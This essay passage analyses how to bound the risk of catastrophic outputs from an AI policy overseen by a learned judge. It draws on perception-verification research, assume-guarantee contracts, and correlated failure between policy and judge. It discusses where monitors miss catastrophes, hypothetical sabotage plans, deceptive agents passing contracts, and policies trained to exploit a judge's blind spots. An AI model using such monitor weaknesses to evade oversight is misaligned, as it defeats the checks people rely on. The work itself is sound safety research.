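ARC's remedy is to notice that the policy and the judge both compute h, and to treat h(x) as a single coin flip that they share. This gives the right answer in the original example. But an analyst who never looks at the judge has no reason to record where the bits come from, since they look random to any practical test that doesn't involve h. The analyst has to study the judge first to know what to keep, so the two analyses are no longer fully separate.

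The same omission can also lead to an estimate of risk where there is none. An engineering assistant might give the dimensions of a beam and the load it can carry, and the judge might recalculate the load and flag any disagreement. If the assistant always calculates correctly, the judge never finds a disagreement. A summary that treats dimensions and load as independent includes plans that the assistant would never write, and nearly all of them would fail the check. This is the same as ARC's problem of impossible activations, except that it occurs at the boundary between the two networks.

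A similar error occurs when several events have a common cause, as with the policy that checks for genuine factors of RSA-2048. If it runs five checks that only genuine factors pass, and one request in 1,000 contains genuine factors, treating the checks as independent gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that all five pass, instead of 10⁻³. If each passed check adds one step to a sabotage plan and the judge flags only plans with all five steps, the estimated probability of a flag is wrong by the same factor. Adding one yes-or-no variable for "genuine factors present" to the summary would make the estimate exact, but whoever writes the summary has to know to include that variable.

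### Tables of error rates

The formula p = s·r + f·(1 − r) already simplifies both the policy and the judge. It reduces the policy to one number, r, and the judge to two, the rates at which it flags catastrophic outputs (s) and harmless ones (f). The result is exact if s and f are the judge's flag rates on this policy's outputs.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used larger tables to study TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers planes along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is heading, and a controller steers accordingly. Like a judge of catastrophe, TaxiNet is a large learned model that sometimes assigns the wrong label, and the safety of the whole system depends on those errors.

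The researchers replaced both the camera and the 24-layer network with tables based on 11,108 images. They used five categories for the plane's position and three for its heading. The counts for heading were:

| True heading | TaxiNet's label: straight | TaxiNet's label: left | TaxiNet's label: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

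Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, when the plane is heading straight, TaxiNet labels it as heading left 30% of the time. A program called PRISM combines these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the plane to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. A much larger network would not slow the calculation, because the size of the tables depends only on the number of categories.

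For rare events, the model's main weakness is that it gives a probability of zero to any error that was not observed. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14%, which would mean a 4% chance of at least one such error in 30 independent images. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals, but they left out unobserved errors because including them made the calculation too slow. In the one case where they could compare the two versions, the intervals hardly differed. This result is less reassuring for a judge of catastrophes, because its most important error may be one that nobody has observed.

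The researchers' model of a safety check has the common-cause problem. The check rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to get wrong, and it rejected 17.9% of images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, giving up after ten rejections in a row. The model assumes the pictures are independent, so the chance of ten rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But fog or a dirty lens could spoil all ten pictures at once, in which case ten rejections would be about as common as those conditions.

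Lighting had a large effect of this kind. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition and calculated the risk of straying too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps. They assumed at least a 90% chance that the plane started on the line and pointed straight ahead.

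| Light in the first and second stretch | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Using one table for all images amounts to assuming that the lighting is chosen at random again at every step. This overstates the risk in constant bright light about tenfold and understates it in constant darkness by almost half. Separate tables solve the problem for conditions someone thought to separate. Testers could likewise give a judge's table separate rows for explosives and for bridge designs, but a kind of catastrophe nobody had thought of would have no row.

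Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, show how to make such a table sound with high probability. Their example is a car that brakes when an object detector notices an obstacle:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, and count how often the detector notices the obstacle in each bin.
2. Replace each detection rate with a confidence interval, strict enough that all the intervals are probably correct at once.
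3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin, which the researchers estimate by fitting a curve to all the data.

The researchers prove that, if the third step widens the intervals enough, the resulting range contains the true probability of avoiding a collision at the user's chosen confidence level. They leave a theoretical study of that condition to future work. In a driving simulator, they built the table from 181,000 observations in 500 drives and compared it with 500 further drives, of which 330 ended in a crash. Their range agreed with the measured crash rate for every bin width they tried, while the range from a table without confidence intervals never did. They calculate the intervals as if the observations were independent, but successive frames from the same drive are probably almost identical.

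For rare errors, soundness requires even more labels. If all 40 rows of a judge's table must be correct with 95% confidence, each row needs 99.875% confidence. The upper bound on the error rate for a row with n labelled outputs and no errors is then about 6.7/n, compared with 3/n for a single row. With 10,000 error-free labels per row, or 400,000 altogether, the bound for each row is still about 7 in 10,000.

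### A smaller model in place of the judge

Testers could also train a small model to imitate the judge and then analyse the small model. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) trained small "student" networks to copy the actions of larger neural networks that control simple machines, such as a pendulum, from images. The students received the machine's exact position and speed instead of an image, which made them simple enough for existing tools to bound everything they could do.

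A student never copies its teacher perfectly, so the researchers measured the difference. They divided the possible starting states into regions, ran student and teacher from 60 random starts in each region, and recorded the largest distance between them in each run. Conformal prediction then gives a bound: on a new run from the same region, the two will stay within the 58th smallest of those 60 distances of each other with at least 95% probability. The researchers widened the student's range of possible paths by this distance and certified a region as safe if the widened range still ended in the goal.

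For the pendulum, the best version certified 79% of the safe regions, and of the regions it certified, 99.85% were safe. For a car climbing a hill, the figures were 72% and 97.9%. But a region counted as safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal, and a region where one start in 100 failed would pass that test 90% of the time.

The guarantee also leaves out the worst 5% of runs, where a rare catastrophe would be. To lower that share to one in a million, testers would need at least 999,999 runs in every region, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite bound. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantees that formal verification normally provides.

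Agreement with the judge is an especially poor measure of a student's success when flags are rare. In the one-in-a-million case, the judge flags about 101 outputs per million, so a student that called everything harmless would agree with it 99.99% of the time. If student and judge disagree on a share δ of outputs, then p is at most p̂ + δ. Testers therefore need δ to be small compared with p, and they can estimate δ only by running the full judge. Even if the student never flagged anything, showing that p is below one in a billion would take three billion comparisons without a disagreement, which is as many calls to the judge as plain counting needs.

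### A generative model in place of real inputs

The systems around a network can be as hard to describe as the network itself. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter in the real world, and calls a generative model, which produces artificial images, the state of the art. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be a small language model that writes requests like those of real users, or one that imitates the policy's outputs so that testers can study the judge without the policy.

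In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to another controller for taxiing planes. They trained a generator on 10,000 simulated runway images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, to produce an image from four numbers. Two of the numbers give the plane's position and heading, and the other two account for everything else, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. They then joined the generator to the controller to form a network with four inputs instead of 128, which made it small enough to verify.

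The researchers divided the plane's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the controller's steering in each. They used these bounds to prove that the controller would keep the plane on the runway from a large set of starting states. If the plane started on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it would reach a small area near the centre within 16 seconds. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but no others. Geng and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee how the generator relates to reality, so the result depends on a major assumption that could be false.

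Generators are most likely to leave out the unusual cases. One of the small generators that Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, a common failure called mode collapse. They chose a better one, but it often produced flawed images when either of the two extra numbers was close to −1 or 1, so they restricted both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the combinations.

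The coverage check measured how close each training image was to the nearest image the generator could produce. The restriction barely changed this score. That may mean the excluded combinations added little, but the score cannot detect situations missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. A generator of user requests would have the same limitation. If a kind of request makes up one in a million, a training set of 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of containing an example.

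### Bounds that include every flag

Sound abstractions of a network avoid this loss, at least for the inputs they cover. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz shrink a network by merging its neurons, the units that compute its activations. For example, suppose a score is 2a + 3b, where a and b are activations. If m is at least as large as both, then 5m is at least as large as the score, so one neuron that computes m can replace the two that compute a and b. When 5m is below the flag threshold, the original score is too.

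The replacement can also raise false alarms. If a is 1, b is 0 and m is 1, the original score is 2 but the abstract one is 5. With a threshold of 4, the small network would raise a flag that the original would not. Whenever this happens, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check until it either proves that no flag is possible or finds an input that raises a flag in the original network.

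This works only if raising an activation has a consistent effect on the score. The method therefore first splits each neuron into up to four copies, according to the signs of its outgoing weights and whether raising it raises or lowers the final score. It can then merge any neurons of the same type within a layer, leaving as few as four per hidden layer. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the method usually made an existing verification tool considerably faster.

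Later methods use different criteria to choose which neurons to merge. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave similarly on sample inputs, but needs further work to handle realistic networks. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports a method 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as an earlier one of the same kind.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the argument into two proofs that a separate program can check. One shows that the small network is safe, and the other shows that it covers everything the original can do. Their method removes neurons with similar ranges and puts an interval in their place. If a neuron's value always lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, the abstraction adds the whole interval from 1.8 to 2.2. The paper describes work in progress and has no experimental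 results yet.

These methods determine whether any input in a region can trigger a flag. To bound a probability with them, testers could divide the input distribution into regions and try to prove that each is free of flags. The probability of a flag, p, is then at most the total probability of the regions where the proof fails. Showing that p is below one in a million would require proofs that cover all but a millionth of the distribution. The worst-case time for a single proof grows exponentially with the size of the network.

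A judge that looks for inconsistencies makes the policy harder to summarize. A sound abstraction of the policy includes every output the policy can produce, and usually many that it can't, such as beam designs with the wrong load. The judge would flag those designs, so the analyst would have to refine the abstraction to exclude them. Each refinement makes the abstraction larger, and one that excludes every impossible output the judge would flag may be nearly as large as the policy.

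## Assume-guarantee contracts between policy and judge

A contract requires less than a summary of the policy, which has to keep every feature that can change the judge's verdict. The policy's developers promise one thing about its outputs, and whoever analyses the judge may rely only on that promise. Computer scientists developed this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in the 1980s to verify systems with many parts without examining every combination of the parts' states.

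### Triples and the basic proof rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues write the basic claim as a triple, ⟨A, M, P⟩, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). M can be any component, A is an assumption about its surroundings, and P is a property rather than a probability. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Writing "true" in place of A means the component needs nothing from its surroundings.

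The simplest proof rule combines two triples:

1. ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: the component M₁ ensures P as long as A holds.
2. ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: the component M₂ ensures A whatever happens around it.
3. Therefore ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩: the two components running together ensure P.

Suppose one team proves that a judge flags every suggestion to use explosives that is written in English, and another team proves that the policy writes only in English. It follows that the judge will flag every suggestion the policy makes to use explosives, even though neither team has looked at the other's network. It is hard to find an assumption that is strong enough for the judge's proof and weak enough for the policy to satisfy.

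### Contracts, refinement and composition

A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. A component fulfils the contract if, on every run, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a separate service supplies valid authorisation data, and the agent guarantees to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the data are invalid, the agent can refund any amount and still fulfil the contract, so nobody can rely on the guarantee until someone has checked the assumption.

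One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much wherever the other contract applies. A judge that recognises explosives in English and French can replace one that handles only English, and the proof about the composed system still holds. Composition joins the contracts of two components into one contract for the whole system. A run fulfils the joint contract exactly when it fulfils both components' contracts, and one component's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumptions. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) derives these operations from a general notion of contract and applies them to the requirements for a parking garage and to timing in car software.

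### Adding probabilities

No learned component meets its contract every time, so the contract has to include a probability. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, adds probabilities to the triple, so that if the environment satisfies A with probability at least p, the system satisfies G with probability at least q.

In their example, a controller shuts down a device. It should send a warning before the shutdown signal but fails to do so 20% of the time. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and 90% of the time without one. The controller's contract guarantees that a warning comes first with probability at least 0.8. Under that assumption alone, the device's contract guarantees a correct shutdown with probability at least 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. Analysing both machines together gives the same figure.

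The method saves much time on larger systems. Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked a protocol that three computers use to agree on a decision. Analyzing the whole system took more than five hours, while the compositional analysis gave the same answer in 30 seconds. For several larger versions, the whole-system analysis ran out of time or memory, but the compositional analysis always finished within eight minutes.

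The results for a second protocol are less encouraging for rare events. In this protocol, a device joining a network picks an address and sends a few probes to check whether another device already uses it. The table shows the probability that the device ends up with an address already in use.

| Probes sent | Exact probability of error | Compositional bound | Bound too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
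| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15 |
| 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 425 |
| 8 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 9,500 |

The bounds are all valid, but they reflect little of the safety gained from the extra probes. A contract states only a few facts about a component, so the rest of the analysis has to allow for the worst behaviour consistent with those facts. When failure requires an unlikely combination of events, the probability of failure in that worst case can be thousands of times higher than the true probability.

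The probabilities in a contract are usually estimates as well. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends the rules to components whose probabilities are known only within limits. The rules carry over if the unknown probabilities may change during a run in response to earlier events, but not straightforwardly if they are fixed, which is closer to the case of a trained judge. Testers can still treat a fixed error rate as one that might vary, since this covers the fixed case too, but the bound may become looser.

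### When each part relies on the other

In the basic rule, the policy's guarantee does not depend on the judge. This is appropriate when the policy answers once and the judge then reads the answer. But ARC hopes for a judge that questions the policy, and then each one's behaviour depends on the other's. Suppose the policy answers honestly if the judge's questions are clear, and the judge asks clear questions if the policy answers honestly. Both statements also hold when the policy lies and the judge's questions are muddled, so together they do not prove that the policy is honest or that the questions are clear.

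Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, explain that sound circular rules depend on induction, either over time or over the formulas to be checked. For induction over time, analysts would have to show that:

- the judge's opening question is clear, whatever the policy does;
- each answer is honest if all the questions so far were clear;
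- each later question is clear if all the answers so far were honest.

Each claim now depends only on earlier events, back to the opening question. Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by first proving a property of one component without any assumption. They use it to prove a property of the other component, which they then use to prove the final guarantee about the first.

When every step of an induction can fail, the failure probabilities can add up. If each of 1,000 questions and answers has a one-in-a-million chance of violating its guarantee, the chance that at least one does can be as high as one in a thousand. A judge that deliberates with the policy at length therefore needs much stronger guarantees at each step than a judge that reads a single answer.

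### The precedent of neural perception

Researchers have already written such contracts for cars and aircraft that use neural networks to interpret camera images. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) consider a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle requires the car to stop in time whenever the network outputs "red". The network's contract requires it to output "red" for images of red lights. Together, the two contracts imply that the car stops in time when the light turns red.

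Nobody can prove the network's contract for every possible image of a red light, so the paper proposes to prove it region by region. An algorithm groups nearby training examples that share a label, and each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A verification program then tries to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label. The researchers tested this on networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions and take only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They started with about 2.7 million labelled inputs and proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe from particular wrong advisories.

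The contract gives no guarantee outside those regions, so the paper calls for guards that check inputs during use and switch to a safe action when an input falls outside. It also notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for learned components. The region contracts work without one by taking the labels of known examples as correct.

The 2023 work by Păsăreanu and colleagues begins at the other end and calculates what the rest of the system needs from the network. The system is the one that steers planes along taxiways using TaxiNet. The researchers put the controller and the plane's movement on one side, and the camera and the network on the other. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The method has four steps:

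1. Check that the controller keeps the plane safe if the network is always right.
2. Remove the network and allow it to report anything at all, however wrong.
3. Find every state in which the plane breaks a safety rule, and work backwards to the reports that make this unavoidable.
4. Forbid those reports and allow all others.

The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that a network satisfies it exactly when the whole system is safe with that network. The assumption therefore allows mistakes that are harmless. For example, in one position near the edge, three of the nine possible reports are safe, and two of those three are wrong.

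The assumptions were small. With three categories for the plane's position, the controller and plane had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 categories, they had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. The size of TaxiNet did not matter because the calculation does not analyze the network.

That completes only half of the basic rule. The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe all the images it might receive. They instead turn the assumption into a monitor that checks TaxiNet's reports and aborts if they violate it. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it forbids some reports that would have been harmless. An analysis based on TaxiNet's measured error rates confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety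 rule. It also showed that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the plane keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

An abort is acceptable for a plane that can stop on the taxiway. The larger obstacle for a policy and a judge is that neither has exact rules, like the controller's, from which analysts could calculate an assumption. If analysts let the policy output anything, as the researchers let TaxiNet report anything, the weakest assumption about a judge that blocks outputs would be that it never lets a catastrophic one through, which only restates the problem.

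### Mixing proofs, tests and assumptions

Developers can support different parts of a contract with different kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines formal proofs, simulated tests and outside assurances into one probability. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if their failures are related.

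One example is a car with automatic emergency braking. It measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar when the car ahead is wide enough and the laser when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, and a short proof shows that the middle one is accurate too. Both guarantees apply in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the developers can spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

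| Example | Scenes that need no testing | Proven safe with the guarantees | Proven safe without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% |

All four figures are lower bounds after eight hours of simulation. In both examples, the part not proven safe shrank roughly in proportion to the scenes that still needed testing. For the drone, it roughly halved, from 0.39% to 0.19%. To improve a bound a thousandfold this way, developers would need guarantees that covered all but about one scene in a thousand. The results apply only to the simulated systems and depend on the manufacturers' claims about the sensors being true.

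With assume-guarantee contracts, a change to one component requires new tests only for that component. This would be valuable for AI developers, who replace their models every few months.

### Contracts for language-model agents

Recent work applies contracts to AI agents that use tools, mostly for rules that a program can check, such as a refund limit. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) notes that a language model can fulfil a contract only with some probability, and treats any two agents that fulfil the same contract as equivalent with respect to it. On this view, a deceptive agent and a benign one are interchangeable if they differ only in behaviour that the contract does not mention.

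*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues for a chain of three contracts. The example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions, the second checks that the robot is certified for its surroundings, and the third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each contract holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97.

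Bensalem and colleagues wrote a position paper, and its numbers are only illustrative. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the layers' probabilities for a language model, and that standard statistics do not apply directly because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. If developers update the model, they can keep the contracts but have to estimate all the probabilities again.

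*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) provides the strongest guarantees. It requires an agent to attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call cannot break the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof is wrong. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. These rules hold even if the agent is malicious, provided that it can act only through the checked calls and that the tool descriptions are accurate.

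No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the two parties appoint an "expert", which can be a fixed language model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict as the truth. In the example, the expert rates the agency's preferred hotel 5, and the agent cannot book it or ask again for a better score. But if the expert had wrongly rated the hotel 8, the agent could still have proved that the booking was allowed, because the proof depends on the rating and not on whether the hotel actually suits the family.

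Ciliberto and colleagues identify two conditions that together ensure a system is safe when it keeps its contract. Fidelity means that the system's records continue to describe the world accurately. Adequacy means that if the records satisfy the contract, any world they accurately describe is safe. For a budget, adequacy follows by arithmetic from the recorded payments, but for a catastrophe that only a learned judge can recognise, it requires the judge to be right.

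### A contract for the policy and the judge

The contract below is an original, unpublished illustration that uses only elementary probability. P(y) is again the probability that the policy outputs y. Q is now the distribution of outputs on which people audited the judge, such as the outputs of an earlier policy. S is a region, meaning a set of outputs that developers can describe.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
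|---|---|---|
| Policy | Inputs come from D | Outputs fall outside S with probability at most δ, and P(y) ≤ B·Q(y) for every output y in S |
| Judge | Outputs come from Q | The missed risk is at most m |

The number B limits how much more often the policy may produce any given output than the audit did. This limit allows the judge's guarantee under Q to apply to a policy with a different distribution.

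Every catastrophic output belongs to one of three groups:

1. The judge flags it. The probability of this is at most p, the probability of any flag.
2. The judge passes it, and it lies outside S. The probability is at most δ.
3. The judge passes it, and it lies inside S. Such outputs have a total probability of at most m under Q, so at most B·m under the policy.

Adding the three gives

r ≤ p + δ + B·m

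Suppose p and δ are both 10⁻⁵ and B is 20. If we audit a million random outputs from Q and find no missed catastrophe, the rule of three gives m ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ + 20 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 8 × 10⁻⁵, or one catastrophe in 12,500 outputs. If the judge blocks every output it flags, the first term drops out and the remaining risk is at most 7 × 10⁻⁵.

Three of these numbers come from tests, and each test has a 5% chance of giving too low a bound, so the guaranteed confidence that all three bounds hold is only 85%. To restore 95% overall, testers would have to replace 3/n with about 4.1/n in each test, which raises the bound to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

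### How much the judge contributes

A clean audit may be weak evidence that the judge is accurate. If Q contains hardly any catastrophes, the judge has almost nothing to miss, so m is small however bad the judge is. A broken judge that never flagged anything would pass the same audit, and because its p would be zero, its bound on r would be slightly lower, at 7 × 10⁻⁵. When catastrophes are this rare in Q, the audit establishes that Q is safe, and the contract extends that result to policies that resemble Q.

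The audit can show that the judge catches catastrophes only if it includes some. Suppose testers add enough that one audited output in a thousand is catastrophic, and the judge flags all of them, about a thousand. Then m is still 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the contract now allows a policy to produce those catastrophes in 2% of its outputs, 20 times the rate in the audit. With such a policy, p would be high and developers would see the flags. If the judge blocked every flagged output, the remaining risk would still be at most 7 × 10⁻⁵.

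This works only if the policy's catastrophes resemble the ones in the audit. A catastrophe that is practically impossible under Q has a very large ratio P(y)/Q(y), so it lies outside S and counts towards δ, where the judge's record doesn't help.

### Whether B can stay small

Small per-token differences between the policy and the audited model multiply, as in importance sampling. If the policy makes each token of some answer 1.1 times as likely, the ratio for 100 tokens is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. With B at 14,000, the term B·m is about 4%, and the bound is useless. Keeping B at 20 limits the average increase in each token's probability to 3% over 100 tokens, or 0.6% over 500.

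B must also hold for every output in S, so a sample of typical outputs cannot establish it. Developers can instead define S as the set of outputs whose ratio is at most B, which makes B correct by definition. If the audit used the same input distribution D, the probabilities of the requests cancel, and a program can check whether any answer is in S by running both models on it and calculating the ratio. Testers then need only 300,000 outputs without a violation to show that δ is at most 10⁻⁵.

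The problem now is that δ can be large. Suppose the policy gives its own answers a probability that is, on average, only 1% higher per token than the audited model gives them. Over 500 tokens, the ratio of the two probabilities would typically be about e⁵, or 150. Most answers would then lie outside S, δ would be close to 1, and the bound would again be useless. Developers could use a monitor like the one for TaxiNet to block every answer outside S, but this would block most of the policy's answers.

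Models that reason before answering make this worse, because the probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and nobody can calculate that sum exactly. Testers can count the reasoning as part of the output, but this makes the output thousands of tokens longer.

Describing S in ordinary terms, such as "designs that follow standard engineering practice", would avoid these calculations, but a program cannot check such a description. Developers would need another learned judge to decide what belongs to S, and that judge would have its own missed risk. A program could check the regions in the drone study because they were simple shapes in a space of five numbers.

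### Each new policy needs a new B

The judge's guarantee concerns only Q, so it still holds when the policy changes. Developers have to re-establish the policy's guarantee by measuring δ again for every new version, and if that version differs too much from Q, they have to repeat the audit. Changes in the requests matter too, because if some kind of request becomes 100 times as common as it was in the audit, the ratio for the answers to it rises 100-fold. Training the policy on the judge's verdicts is especially risky, because it can favour outputs that the judge wrongly passes.

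Replacing the judge takes less work. Reviewers have already labelled the audited outputs that the old judge passed, so they need to label only those that the old judge flagged and the new one passes. The audit is a fair test of the new judge only if developers did not train that judge on the audited outputs.

At one a minute, the million audits would take one reviewer about eight years. Developers could instead ignore the judge and label the new policy's own outputs. If 37,500 random outputs contain no catastrophe, the rule of three gives the same bound of 8 × 10⁻⁵ after about four months of work. The shared audit therefore saves labels only if developers reuse it for at least 27 policies that are all close enough to Q.

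Drawing a twentieth of the audited outputs from the policy itself guarantees a bound of B = 20 with δ = 0, because every output, however long, is then at most 20 times as likely under the policy as under Q. But those 50,000 outputs, if clean, would on their own limit the policy's missed risk to 6 × 10⁻⁵, which equals B·m, so the contract adds nothing. The contract helps only when the new policy is similar to Q for a reason that developers can verify without labels.

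### What developers can guarantee today

The remaining weakness is that the guarantee about m depends on human reviewers recognising catastrophes, whereas the rules for the taxiing plane use metres and degrees, which instruments can measure. If reviewers recognise only half of the catastrophes they see, m doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. If they never recognise some kind of catastrophe, the audit gives no bound for that kind.

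| Premise | Evidence available today | What developers still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| p is at most 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 runs without a flag | Real requests follow D |
| Outputs leave S with probability at most 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 runs, each checked by a program | Real requests follow D, and a program can check S |
| No output in S is more than 20 times likelier than under Q | The two models' probabilities for each output | The policy is almost identical to the audited model |
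| m is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ | A million human audits | Reviewers recognise every kind of catastrophe |

Evidence for p is easy to get, while evidence for m is possible to get but takes substantial resources. The premise about the ratio is the most likely to fail in practice, because developers release a new policy to change its behaviour.

Some guarantees do not need the judge. If developers can state a danger as a precise rule about tool calls, such as a limit on spending or file access, the proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues require can exclude it for any policy, under their assumptions about the sandbox and the tools. The engineering assistant is different because a person carries out its suggestions, and a rule about the assistant's own tool calls does not cover what that person builds.

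## When policy and judge fail on the same cases

No precise rule covers everything the engineering assistant might suggest, so its developers may still want a learned judge as a second safeguard that blocks whatever it flags. A catastrophe then gets through only if the policy suggests something catastrophic and the judge passes it. The rates of these two failures can be multiplied only if the failures are unrelated. In that case, if the policy suggests something catastrophic once in 10,000 requests and the judge misses one catastrophe in ten, one request in 100,000 ends in an unblocked catastrophe.

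### The probability that both fail

Let a be the probability that the policy's answer to a random request is catastrophic, which is the true risk r. Let b be the probability that the judge would pass a catastrophic answer to a random request. Every request counts towards b, including those the policy handles safely. Developers could estimate b by writing a catastrophic answer to each of a sample of requests and counting how many the judge passes. The missed risk is the probability that both failures occur together:

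P(both) = ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the policy's failures and the judge's. It is zero if the failures are unrelated and positive if they coincide more often than chance predicts. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to two language models that accept the same false claim.

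The two rates alone already set limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

With a = 10⁻⁴ and b = 0.1, P(both) can be anything from zero to 10⁻⁴. The square root is about 0.003, which gives these results:

| Correlation, ρ | P(both) | Share of the policy's catastrophes that the judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% |
| 0.003 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% |
| 0.01 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| 0.02 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% |
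| 0.03 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% |

A correlation of 0.03 between policy and judge failures makes the judge useless here, although most researchers would consider it negligible. It is the highest correlation possible when the policy fails on a fraction a = 10⁻⁴ of requests and the judge would fail on a fraction b = 0.1. At this maximum, the judge fails on every request where the policy does, but the correlation stays low because the policy succeeds on most of the requests where the judge fails. When a is much smaller than b, the maximum is about √(a(1−b)/b), so it shrinks as catastrophes become rarer, falling to 0.003 at a = 10⁻⁶ with b unchanged.

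A judge with b = 0.1 reduces risk tenfold if its failures are independent of the policy's, and complete overlap cancels that reduction whether a is 1% or one in a million. The rarer catastrophes are, the smaller the correlation ρ at complete overlap. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report a normalised correlation, which is ρ divided by the largest value the error rates allow. It is 1 in the last row of the table.

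### Why separately built parts fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the teams make related mistakes even if they never communicate, contrary to what the engineers had hoped.

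Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that fail on input x. If two programs come from separate random draws, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this gives

P(both) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 26%, although neither coin affects the other.

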